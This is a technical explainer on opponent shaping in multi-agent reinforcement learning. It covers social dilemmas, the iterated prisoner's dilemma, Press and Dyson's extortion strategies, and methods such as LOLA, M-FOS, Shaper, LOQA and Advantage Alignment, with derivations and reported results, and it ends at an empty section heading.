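# Learning-aware agents at scale: opponent shaping with advantages, sequence models and language models

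## Social dilemmas, learning agents and opponent shaping

Opponent shaping is a branch of multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies several learning programs, or agents, acting in the same environment. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after it acts and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. If the other agents are also learning, one agent's actions become part of the experience they learn from, and so affect how they behave later. An agent that practises opponent shaping acts to steer what its co-players, the other agents in the game, learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea. The paper used the word "opponents" for convenience, and it remains in the names of methods, although the co-players are often potential partners.

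Most of the research concerns social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone does so. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) give pollution and arms races as examples in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. They also point out that multi-agent learning has had great success in zero-sum games and in games where all agents share the same goal, but that this success does not carry over to games between those extremes.

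### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and receive these payoffs (the agent's first, the co-player's second):

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

With these numbers, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Defecting therefore earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the co-player does, but if both defect, each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would get if both cooperated. Many papers subtract 2 from every payoff, which leaves the game the same. Adding 2 to their scores puts them on the scale of this table.

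In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players meet repeatedly and see what happened in earlier rounds. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward $k$ rounds ahead weighted by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Foerster and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.96$.

A player's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The simplest policies that can react to past play are memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating fully describe such a policy, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table below, the player's own last move comes first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the co-player defected.

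| Policy | Start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. It became famous through the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across all the settings, contradicting tit-for-tat's reputation as the best way to play. Researchers who study learning agents use tit-for-tat as the plainest example of a policy that rewards cooperation and punishes defection.

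A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, since a player who cooperates in some round loses 1 and gets nothing back. Two tit-for-tat players, who each earn 1 a round, are also in equilibrium if the discount factor $\gamma$ is high enough. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation earns 2, then −1 when the co-player retaliates. This is better than cooperating throughout only if $2-\gamma > 1+\gamma$, or $\gamma < 1/2$. Defecting forever earns 2 and then 0 in every later round, which is better than 1 in every round only below the same threshold. At $\gamma = 0.96$ both pairs are therefore equilibria, although the tit-for-tat players earn 1 a round and the defectors earn nothing. Folk theorems show that the repeated game has infinitely many other equilibria.

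### Naive learners and why they defect

Three quantities recur in nearly all the methods. The action value, or Q-value, is the discounted future reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\Big]$$

The advantage measures how much better that action is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation:

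$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,Q(s,a')$$

The policy gradient is a direction of change for the policy's adjustable parameters $\theta$, in a neural network its weights. It is the direction in which the expected total reward $J$ rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ points towards parameters that make the chosen action more likely. Multiplying it by the advantage makes actions that turned out better than average more frequent and the rest rarer. In practice, the agent plays many games, estimates the advantages from the rewards it received, and updates its parameters by a small step.

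A naive learner applies this rule to its own reward and treats its co-players as a fixed part of the environment. In the IPD the arithmetic works against cooperation from the start. Take a co-player that responds only to the agent's last move, cooperating with probability $p$ if the agent cooperated and $q$ if it defected. Cooperating now costs 1. In the next round it raises the chance of receiving 2 by $p-q$. Hence

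$$Q(s,\text{cooperate})-Q(s,\text{defect})=-1+2\gamma\,(p-q)$$

With $\gamma=0.96$, cooperation has the higher value only if $p-q$ exceeds about 0.52, so the co-player has to reciprocate quite strongly. A randomly initialised policy seldom does, and it is as likely to reward defection as cooperation. Defection therefore has the positive advantage for both agents, and both shift towards it. As each agent's probability of cooperating falls towards zero in every situation, the gap between $p$ and $q$ also closes, which removes what little incentive the other had to cooperate. Over 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners ended with an average payoff of 0.02 per round on the scale above, almost exactly that of permanent mutual defection.

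*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) both start from two separate difficulties behind this result. The first is that the environment is non-stationary. The co-player changes as it learns, so the rewards an agent has measured may no longer be available later. The agent's own behaviour helps to cause this change. If it defects, the co-player learns that cooperating is not rewarded, and the naive learner's gradient has no term for this effect. The second difficulty is equilibrium selection. The repeated game has many equilibria, so a learning rule that reliably settles into one of them may still settle into the worst. Training all the agents together, with shared information, avoids the non-stationarity, but Meulemans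 and colleagues note that this usually takes too many resources and is impossible when different parties develop their agents separately.

### Extortion

An agent that knows its co-player is adapting can do better than cooperate. The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how in a paper that surprised a field with decades of work on the game behind it. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that certain memory-one policies enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, no matter how the other side plays. They named these zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. The extortionate ones among them guarantee that

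$$s_X-P=\chi\,(s_Y-P),\qquad \chi>1$$

where $s_X$ is the extortioner's average score, $s_Y$ the co-player's, $P$ the payoff of mutual defection and $\chi$ the extortion factor. In the payoff table above $P$ is 0, so the extortioner simply earns $\chi$ times as much as its co-player.

For $\chi=2$, their formula yields, among others, a policy that cooperates with probability 0.8 after CC or DC and never after CD or DD. This is tit-for-tat, except that it answers cooperation with defection one time in five. A co-player that always cooperates gets 1 in four rounds out of five and −1 in the fifth, an average of 0.6, while the extortioner averages 1.2, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. If the co-player cooperates in only half the rounds, at random, the averages drop to 0.3 and 0.6. If it never cooperates, both get 0. The co-player's best reply is therefore to always cooperate,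 even though the extortioner gains twice as much. Setting $\chi=1$ makes the relation fair, and tit-for-tat is one of the resulting policies.

Press and Dyson considered a victim that improves its own score by small steps along the gradient, as a naive learner does. In their simulations, with the more common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 5, all ten such players reached full cooperation, though they did not prove that every path leads there. The extortioner ended with 3.94 a round and the victim with 1.59, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each 3.

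If two extortionate players each enforce a score twice the other's, both must score zero, as the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak remarked in the Edge website's discussion *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012).

### LOLA: anticipating the co-player's next step

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the algorithm of Foerster and colleagues, puts the co-player's learning into the agent's objective. Write $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ for agent 1's expected return when the two agents have parameters $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$, and $V^2$ for agent 2's. A naive learner improves $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$. A LOLA agent improves the return it will get after the co-player has taken one naive learning step:

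$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the co-player's step. That step depends on $\theta^1$, because what the co-player learns depends on how agent 1 behaves, and LOLA differentiates through it. With a first-order approximation the update becomes

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

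with $\delta$ as agent 1's own step size. The term in $\delta$ alone is the naive gradient. In the added term, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ records which changes in the co-player would benefit agent 1, and the mixed second derivative records how agent 1 can tilt the co-player's learning in that direction.

Two LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged 0.94 a round over 50 runs of the IPD, and in most runs their policies resembled tit-for-tat. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the average fell to 0.83 and scores varied more between runs. A LOLA agent scored 0.72 against a naive learner, which scored 0.46, so an agent benefited from switching to LOLA even if the other did not. Meulemans and colleagues later addressed the open question of why two agents that each try to steer the other end up cooperating.

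To compute its update, a LOLA agent needs to know the co-player's parameters, reward and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the parameters from observed behaviour in the Coin Game, a small grid world where a player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, and the other player loses 2 points if the coin was the other player's colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time with the true parameters and about 60% with estimated ones, where picking up coins at random would give 50%. LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead, and its mixed second derivative is hard to estimate from sampled games, so the noise makes learning unstable.

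LOLA also assumes that its co-player is naive, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant": each agent expects the other to yield to its shaping and doesn't allow for being shaped itself. Both can lose heavily as a result. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), pairs of LOLA agents averaged about −86 points in the game of Chicken, where two players head for each other and each loses 100 points if neither swerves. Several successors repaired parts of the algorithm. The method in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) blends LOLA with a more cautious update that has convergence guarantees, and COLA looks for a pair of updates in which each agent's expectation of the other is correct. Both methods still differentiate through the co-player's learning.

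### M-FOS and Shaper: learning to shape over many episodes

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), the method of Lu and colleagues, avoids the derivatives by treating shaping as a game to learn, and it needs no model of how the co-player learns. Each move in this "meta-game" is a whole episode of the ordinary game. Before each episode, a meta-policy takes the two players' latest policies as input and chooses the one its agent will play next. The co-player then updates in its usual way. After 100 episodes, standard reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm updates the meta-policy to increase the agent's total reward across them. Against a naive learner in the IPD, M-FOS earned 1.49 a round while the learner earned −0.14. This is harsher than extortion proper, since a co-player that always defected would have earned at least 0. M-FOS first rewarded cooperation, then switched between extortion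 and outright defection faster than the naive learner could adapt with its small updates. Against a co-player that computed its best reply to each new policy, M-FOS settled into a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and earned 1.29 a round.

Lu and colleagues also reported that M-FOS could exploit LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, scoring 1.27 to LOLA's −0.09, but not when trained with reinforcement learning, where it scored 0.97 to LOLA's 0.98. Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate, scoring 0.99 each, under a schedule that paired them mostly with naive learners at first and with each other later. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) record that the experimenters were surprised to see tit-for-tat reappear in LOLA and extortion in M-FOS. Meulemans and colleagues showed that the M-FOS update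 gives the current episode too much weight relative to future ones.

M-FOS uses one network to play and another to choose how to play, and in its full form it was practical only for small games. Khan and colleagues merged the two into a single recurrent network, Shaper, which keeps its memory from one episode to the next and clears it only after a whole series. The memory holds both what has happened in the current episode, which is necessary for a policy like tit-for-tat, and how the co-player has changed over earlier episodes, which is necessary for shaping. They trained Shaper with evolution strategies, a method that tries random variations of the weights and moves towards the better ones. Their hardest test put the prisoner's dilemma into a grid world where agents see only part of the map and must gather "cooperate" or "defect" tokens before they can interact. Shaper scored 22.4 points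 an episode and its naive co-player 21.5, compared with 5.6 each when two naive learners played each other. The study also cast doubt on the Coin Game as a benchmark. A method without memory did as well as Shaper in that game, because the positions of players and coins often show who has just defected.

### What a practical method needs

By 2024, opponent shaping worked, but mostly in games small enough to describe in a few numbers, and often with information that no agent would have about a stranger. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a usable algorithm should give unbiased gradient estimates without needing higher derivatives or access to the co-players' policies or learning rules. It should also cope with co-players that learn from batches of many games at once, as real learning systems do, and work with large networks that read long histories. One can add that it should handle richer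 games, in which cooperation takes many steps rather than a single action. Weis and colleagues raise a further objection to all the earlier work. LOLA-style methods depend on rigid assumptions about how the co-player learns, while M-FOS and Shaper depend on dividing the population into naive agents that update often and shapers that update rarely. Neither condition is guaranteed among independent agents.

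An agent needs a long history when its co-player learns. The co-player's current behaviour depends on games from long ago, through every update it has made since, and only an agent that remembers those games can see in which direction the co-player is changing. Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives no advantage against a player with a fixed memory-one policy, but their result does not cover a co-player that learns.

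Sequence models provide that kind of memory. A sequence model is a neural network whose every output depends on a long series of earlier inputs. A recurrent network carries a running summary from step to step, while a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes the earlier inputs directly. After training on varied situations, such a network can adapt to a new one without changing its weights, because it has a longer history to use as input. This is called in-context learning. A naive learner, by contrast, changes its weights between episodes and does not retain the details of past ones. Khan and colleagues observed in-context adaptation when Shaper played the IPD against a naive learner that stopped learning after two episodes. Shaper's weights were also fixed, but it began to defect if the co-player had stopped learning in a cooperative state. Shaper earned 1.2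 per round, while a version whose memory they wiped between episodes did not change its play and earned 0.75.

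## LOQA: influencing the co-player's action values

Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness (LOQA) shapes a co-player without calculating its learning step. A learning co-player will come to favour the actions that earn it more, and the agent's behaviour partly determines which actions those are. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, turn this into an algorithm by assuming that the co-player picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

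$$\pi^2(b\mid s)\approx\frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q^2(s,b')}$$

Here $b$ is the co-player's action and $Q^2$ is its action value. The formula is a softmax, so better actions are more likely, but worse ones keep some probability. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the Q-values. Equal values give each action a 50% chance, while a lead of 1 gives the better action 73% and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

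### From the agent's replies to the co-player's policy

LOQA estimates the co-player's Q-value for an action $b_t$ from the game just played, by adding up the discounted rewards the co-player went on to receive:

$$\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t)=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,r^2_k$$

Those rewards depend on how the agent replied. The agent can therefore work out how a change in its own parameters $\theta^1$ would alter the co-player's Q-value, using the same device as an ordinary policy gradient:

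$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,r^2_k\sum_{t<j\le k}\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_j\mid s_j)\Big]$$

Each of the agent's replies $a_j$ gets credit for the co-player's rewards that came after it. The agent has to differentiate only its own policy in the formula.

The next step puts $\hat Q^2$ into the softmax, which gives an estimated co-player policy $\hat\pi^2$ that depends on $\theta^1$. A single game shows the return of only one action in each situation, the one the co-player took. For the other actions LOQA uses the output of a neural network trained to predict $Q^2$, and treats it as a constant. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, show that the gradient then takes a simple form:

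$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)=\big(1-\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t)$$

The probability of any particular game is a product of both players' action probabilities. An ordinary policy gradient drops the co-player's factors, because it treats them as independent of $\theta^1$. LOQA replaces them with $\hat\pi^2$ and so keeps a second term:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A^1(s_t,a_t,b_t)\big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)+\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

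The advantage $A^1$ now depends on both players' actions. When the co-player does something that benefits the agent, the second term changes the agent's replies to raise the co-player's return from that action. When the action harms the agent, the term lowers that return. The calculation doesn't use the co-player's parameters, its learning step $\Delta\theta^2$, or the mixed second derivative that makes LOLA noisy, and it takes about as much computation as an ordinary policy gradient. Multiplying out the second term leads to the product of the two players' advantages, which Duque and colleagues used as the basis for their own method.

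LOQA has to estimate the agent's advantage, the co-player's return after each action, and the co-player's Q-values for the actions it did not take. The plain gradient estimator was too noisy to work well, so Aghajohari and colleagues used a lower-variance version called loaded DiCE.

LOQA requires the co-player's reward at every step. In the experiments, each agent also had access to the co-player's actual Q-network. The paper notes that an agent could train its own estimate of that network instead, but it would still need the rewards. This information is available in self-play but may not be with an unfamiliar co-player. The researchers' conference talk, *Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness* (2024), listed unknown rewards and Q-values among the unsolved problems, along with games of more than two players.

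### One step of the prisoner's dilemma in numbers

Suppose both players start by cooperating with probability 0.5, and count the co-player's rewards only for the current round and the next. In the current round, the co-player expects 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. In the next round, it expects 0.5 in either case because the agent does not react, and discounting by 0.96 makes this 0.48. Its Q-values are 0.48 for cooperating and 1.48 for defecting, and the softmax gives it a 73% chance of defecting.

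If the agent retaliates by always defecting after a defection, the co-player's expected reward in the following round falls from 0.5 to −0.5, which lowers its Q-value for defecting to 0.52. If the agent also cooperates whenever the co-player has cooperated, it is playing tit-for-tat, and the co-player's Q-value for cooperating rises to 1.44.

| Agent cooperates after cooperation / after defection | Q(cooperate) | Q(defect) | Co-player's chance of defecting |
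|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.48 | 1.48 | 73% |
| 50% / 0% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 51% |
| 100% / 0% | 1.44 | 0.52 | 28% |

The gradient moves the agent in this direction from the random start. The agent cooperates with probability $p$ after the co-player has cooperated and with probability $q$ after the co-player has defected. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 in that round, so the ordinary policy gradient pushes both $p$ and $q$ down with a strength of 1.

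LOQA's second term makes the net push on $p$ upward. When the co-player cooperates, the agent earns 1 more than its average, so its advantage is +1. Raising $p$ increases the co-player's Q-value for cooperating at a rate of $2\gamma=1.92$. Multiplied by the factor $1-\hat\pi^2=0.73$, this gives an upward push of 1.40, which exceeds the 1 that the agent loses by cooperating. When the co-player defects, the agent's advantage is −1 and the factor is 0.27, so the second term pushes $q$ down by a further 0.52. The agent therefore becomes more likely to cooperate after the co-player cooperates and less likely to do so after it defects.

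### Results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Aghajohari and colleagues trained a memory-one LOQA agent on 50-round games, 2,048 at a time. After about 15 minutes on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the agent's five cooperation probabilities resembled tit-for-tat but did not reach 0 or 1. This is partly because the softmax always leaves the estimated co-player somewhat unpredictable. Successful agents also soon cooperate all the time, and without defections to respond to, they gradually become less likely to retaliate. Training for longer can therefore make the policy worse.

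The paper reports this learned policy for the IPD, but not scores against other methods. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the policy in only one of three runs with the published settings.

### The Coin Game

The main comparison used the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid, usually 3 by 3. A player who leaves on one side re-enters on the other. A red or blue coin lies on a random square, and when a player picks it up by moving there, another coin appears. As in the LOLA experiments, a player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, and the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their color.

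Taking a coin of the other player's colour is equivalent to defecting. Lu and colleagues note that two players who grab every coin average 0, because their gains are offset by the losses they cause each other. In the version that Aghajohari and colleagues used, players who leave each other's coins alone earn about 0.35 a step. Scores from different papers are not always comparable, because the rules vary. Duque and colleagues state the penalty as 3 instead of 2, and Lee and colleagues keep one coin of each colour on the grid at all times.

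The game is harder to learn than the IPD because a player must first learn to reach coins and because retaliation takes several moves. The LOQA agent was a recurrent network that took the grid and both players' previous actions as input. It trained against earlier versions of itself, drawn at random from a store of up to 10,000. Aghajohari and colleagues then played ten trained agents, each from a different random seed, for 50 episodes against M-FOS, POLA and simple fixed players.

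Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) introduced POLA, a successor to LOLA, in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*. They found that LOLA often learned constant defection in the IPD when its policies were neural networks. This was partly because LOLA may update two networks differently when their weights differ, even if they behave identically. POLA instead limits how far each update changes the agent's behaviour. This requires many small optimisation steps within each update, and the agent must also differentiate through the co-player's steps.

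LOQA agents earned about 0.30 a step with each other, close to the 0.35 of full cooperation. Against a player that always defects, they lost 0.05 a step, and POLA agents lost 0.03. An agent that never retaliates loses about 0.31 in that match, so both kinds of agent had learned to defend themselves. The paper's main text gives training times of 2 hours on one A100 for LOQA and 8 hours for POLA. Its appendix gives 15 minutes for LOQA, with smaller batches of games. When the researchers removed either self-play or the store of earlier agents, LOQA still worked, but its agents cooperated a little less with each other and were easier to exploit.

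The methods differed most on larger grids, where coins are further away and an agent is less likely to discover retaliation by chance. Aghajohari and colleagues ran three seeds of each method on grids from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7. To pass their strictest test, an agent had to score at least 0.2 with agents trained by the same method and at least −0.2 against an agent that always defected, with scores adjusted for the longer distances. Every LOQA run passed on grids up to 6 by 6, and two of the three passed at 7 by 7. No POLA or M-FOS run passed on any grid larger than 3 by 3. On the easier tests, which all three methods could pass, LOQA was at least ten times faster than the other two.

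The comparison favours LOQA in two ways. The researchers set the strict threshold high because LOQA was scoring much higher than the others on large grids. They also gave LOQA larger batches for this experiment, but ran POLA and M-FOS with their published settings on every grid. POLA and M-FOS might have done better with more careful tuning. The difference in speed is easier to attribute to the methods themselves, since LOQA omits the part of POLA's calculation that takes the most compute.

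### When the co-player does not follow the softmax

Some learners do behave as LOQA assumes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a softmax is the best policy for an agent that maximises its expected reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The weight of that bonus, called the temperature, determines how random the policy is. LOQA's formula has a temperature of 1, but its own agents had a temperature of 0 (no bonus) in the IPD and only 0.1 in the Coin Game, so even they do not fit the formula exactly.

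A fixed temperature also makes the assumption sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma were five times as large, the dilemma would be the same, but the 28% chance of defecting in the last row of the table would drop to 1%. Duque and colleagues include an adjustable factor in the exponent that can correct for this.

In their talk, Aghajohari and colleagues presented the softmax more as a stand-in for the policy the co-player will reach by learning than as a description of its present behaviour. Read this way, the assumption suits many reward-maximising learners, because lowering the Q-value of defection makes nearly all of them eventually defect less. It can still be badly wrong about how much and how soon their behaviour changes. A naive learner's policy lags behind its Q-values because it takes small steps, while a co-player that always plays its best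 response switches all at once. In the second row of the table, where defecting is still ahead by 0.04, the best-responding co-player would defect every time, although the softmax gives 51%. In the third row it would never defect.

If the co-player does not learn, the second term in LOQA's gradient describes an influence that does not exist, and the agent may give up reward trying to teach it. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA cannot shape players who do not act on their Q-values. They also restrict it to games with a limited set of actions, because continuous actions turn the sum in the softmax into an integral, which Duque and colleagues describe as intractable.

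A learning-aware co-player breaks the assumption in another way. Its Q-values describe the rewards it can expect while both policies stay as they are, but it may accept a lower reward now to change what the agent learns. An extortioner, for instance, will hold out against retaliation that would make a softmax player back down. LOQA agents face a mild form of this mismatch throughout training, because their co-players are also LOQA agents. They still learn to cooperate, probably because both sides are pushing towards reciprocity. The Coin Game league measured how well LOQA's final policies play, but it did not test whether LOQA can steer an unfamiliar learner, such as a different kind of shaper, because the league's LOQA and POLA agents no longer updated their weights.

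### Best Response Shaping

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans et al., 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, uses a more demanding model of the co-player. It trains a second network, the "detective", to earn as much as possible against whichever agent it meets. Before each move, the detective simulates how the agent would respond to each of its options over a short continuation of the game. Its choices therefore depend on the agent's policy, and the agent can differentiate through them. In the Coin Game, the resulting agents scored 0.33 with each other, compared with 0.23 for POLA, but against a player that always defects, they lost 0.11 a step and POLA lost 0.03. A tree-search player, which simulates many continuations to approximate the best reply, cooperated fully with these agents but earned more by sometimes defecting against POLA. Training took 48 hours on half an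 A100. Cooperation between copies depended on an extra training term, in which the agent plays itself and, in effect, maximises the two players' combined reward. Without that term, the agents learned policies resembling extortion and did not cooperate with each other. LOQA replaces the detective with the softmax formula and has no shared-reward term.

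## Advantage Alignment: shaping as a change to the advantage

Advantage Alignment keeps LOQA's assumption that the co-player chooses actions by a softmax over its Q-values, but reduces the shaping calculation to a multiplication. A policy-gradient agent already estimates its own advantage at every step. Duque and colleagues add to that estimate the co-player's advantage multiplied by a running total of the agent's own past advantages. The rest of the training algorithm stays the same.

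### Deriving the objective

The derivation starts from the second term of LOQA's gradient, which gives the agent credit for influencing what the co-player does:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^1_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

$A^1_t$ is short for $A^1(s_t,a_t,b_t)$. A factor $\beta$ in the softmax sets how sharply the co-player responds to differences in value. The logarithm of the softmax then has two parts:

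$$\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)=\beta\,Q^2(s_t,b_t)-\log\sum_{b'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^2(s_t,b')\big)$$

The second part is the normalising term, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Duque and colleagues drop it and keep only $\beta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s_t,b_t)$. They call this an approximation, but it introduces no error on average if the advantages are exact. The normalising term depends only on the situation, and the agent's advantages in any one situation average to zero, so the product of the two also averages to zero. Dropping the term also removes the integral that made LOQA impractical for continuous actions.

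As in LOQA, the agent's parameters affect $Q^2$ through its replies in later rounds. Written with the co-player's advantages instead of its rewards, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s_t,b_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}A^2_k\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_k\mid s_k)\Big]$$

Putting this back into the first formula pairs the agent's advantage in each round with the co-player's advantage in every later round. Grouping the pairs by the later round, and now calling that round $t$, leads to the published objective:

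$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

These steps give all past rounds the same weight, as Duque and colleagues did in the first version of the paper, so the discount $\gamma^{t-k}$ on older rounds does not follow from them. For their experiments, they used a third variant because it worked better. It sums the past advantages without discounting and divides by $1+t$, which is close to averaging them.

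Adding the ordinary policy gradient gives a rule of the usual form with a modified advantage:

$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

$A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the two players' advantages in the current round. The sum in brackets measures whether the game has so far gone better or worse for the agent than expected, with recent rounds counting most. $\beta$ sets the weight of the whole term, and the single $\gamma$ in front accounts for the one-round delay before the agent can respond. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions that benefit the co-player if the game has gone better than expected, and less likely if it has gone worse.

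### From past advantages to tit-for-tat

Suppose that $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=1$, and the players have played one round. Cooperating now would leave the agent 0.5 below its average and the co-player 1.5 above its own, so $A^1_t=-0.5$ and $A^2_t=+1.5$. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was +1, the total is

$$-0.5+1\times0.9\times(0.9\times1)\times1.5=+0.715$$

and training reinforces cooperation. If the previous advantage was −1, the total is −1.715. A naive learner would use −0.5 in both cases, so the added term reverses its judgment in the first case and strengthens it in the second.

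In the prisoner's dilemma, the past advantage reflects how the co-player behaved. Take two players who choose at random and do not yet react to each other. Each averages 0.5 a round, so an agent's advantage is its payoff minus 0.5. This is positive whenever the co-player cooperated and negative whenever it defected, regardless of the agent's own move. Cooperating in the next round costs the agent 0.5 relative to its average and gives the co-player 1. With $\beta=2$, the results are as follows:

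| Previous round (agent's move first) | Agent's advantage in that round | Modified advantage of cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| CC | +0.5 | +0.31 |
| CD | −1.5 | −2.93 |
| DC | +1.5 | +1.93 |
| DD | −0.5 | −1.31 |

The signs match tit-for-tat, but only if $\beta$ is large enough. At $\beta=1$ the entry for CC would be about −0.10, and the agent would move away from mutual cooperation. The opening round has no past advantages, so only the ordinary advantage applies, and it favours defection until the co-player has begun to reciprocate.

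The first version of the paper named the four combinations of signs. When the agent's past advantage is positive, the "cooperative" case promotes actions that help the co-player, and the "empathetic" case suppresses actions that harm it. When the past advantage is negative, the "vengeful" case suppresses helpful actions and the "spiteful" case promotes harmful ones. Duque and colleagues found the spiteful case counterintuitive and suggested it works as a deterrent, like mutually assured destruction.

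### The PPO version and the link to earlier methods

Because the method changes only the advantage, it fits into Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Let $r$ be the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Proximal Advantage Alignment maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{r\,A^*_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A^*_t\}\big]$$

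where the clip function holds $r$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Once the probability of a good action has risen by the fraction $\epsilon$, raising it further brings no gain in that update. The formula is PPO's own, with $A^*_t$ in place of $A^1_t$. The PPO version did better than the plain one in the largest of the paper's games and worse in the Coin Game and the negotiation game.

Duque and colleagues also claim that earlier shaping methods align advantages implicitly. For LOQA this follows almost directly, because its second term is the same as theirs except for the factor $1-\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)$.

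The proof for LOLA assumes an idealised policy in which each of the co-player's action probabilities can change independently. It rewrites LOLA's extra term as a sum of products of the two players' advantages, although these products pair different rounds from those in Advantage Alignment. The proof has a gap because it uses the derivative $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ and so treats the co-player's learning step as fixed, whereas LOLA shapes its co-player through $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$. The same algebra applied to LOLA's own derivative also produces products of the two advantages, so the connection is plausible, but the published proof does not establish it.

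A third theorem states that the added term leaves Nash equilibria unchanged, because the advantages are zero there. This holds when the players do not randomise, but when they do, the co-player's reward can still depend on the agent's action. The theorem also covers the equilibrium in which both players always defect, so the term does not help agents that have already settled there and has to take effect earlier in training.

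### The iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game

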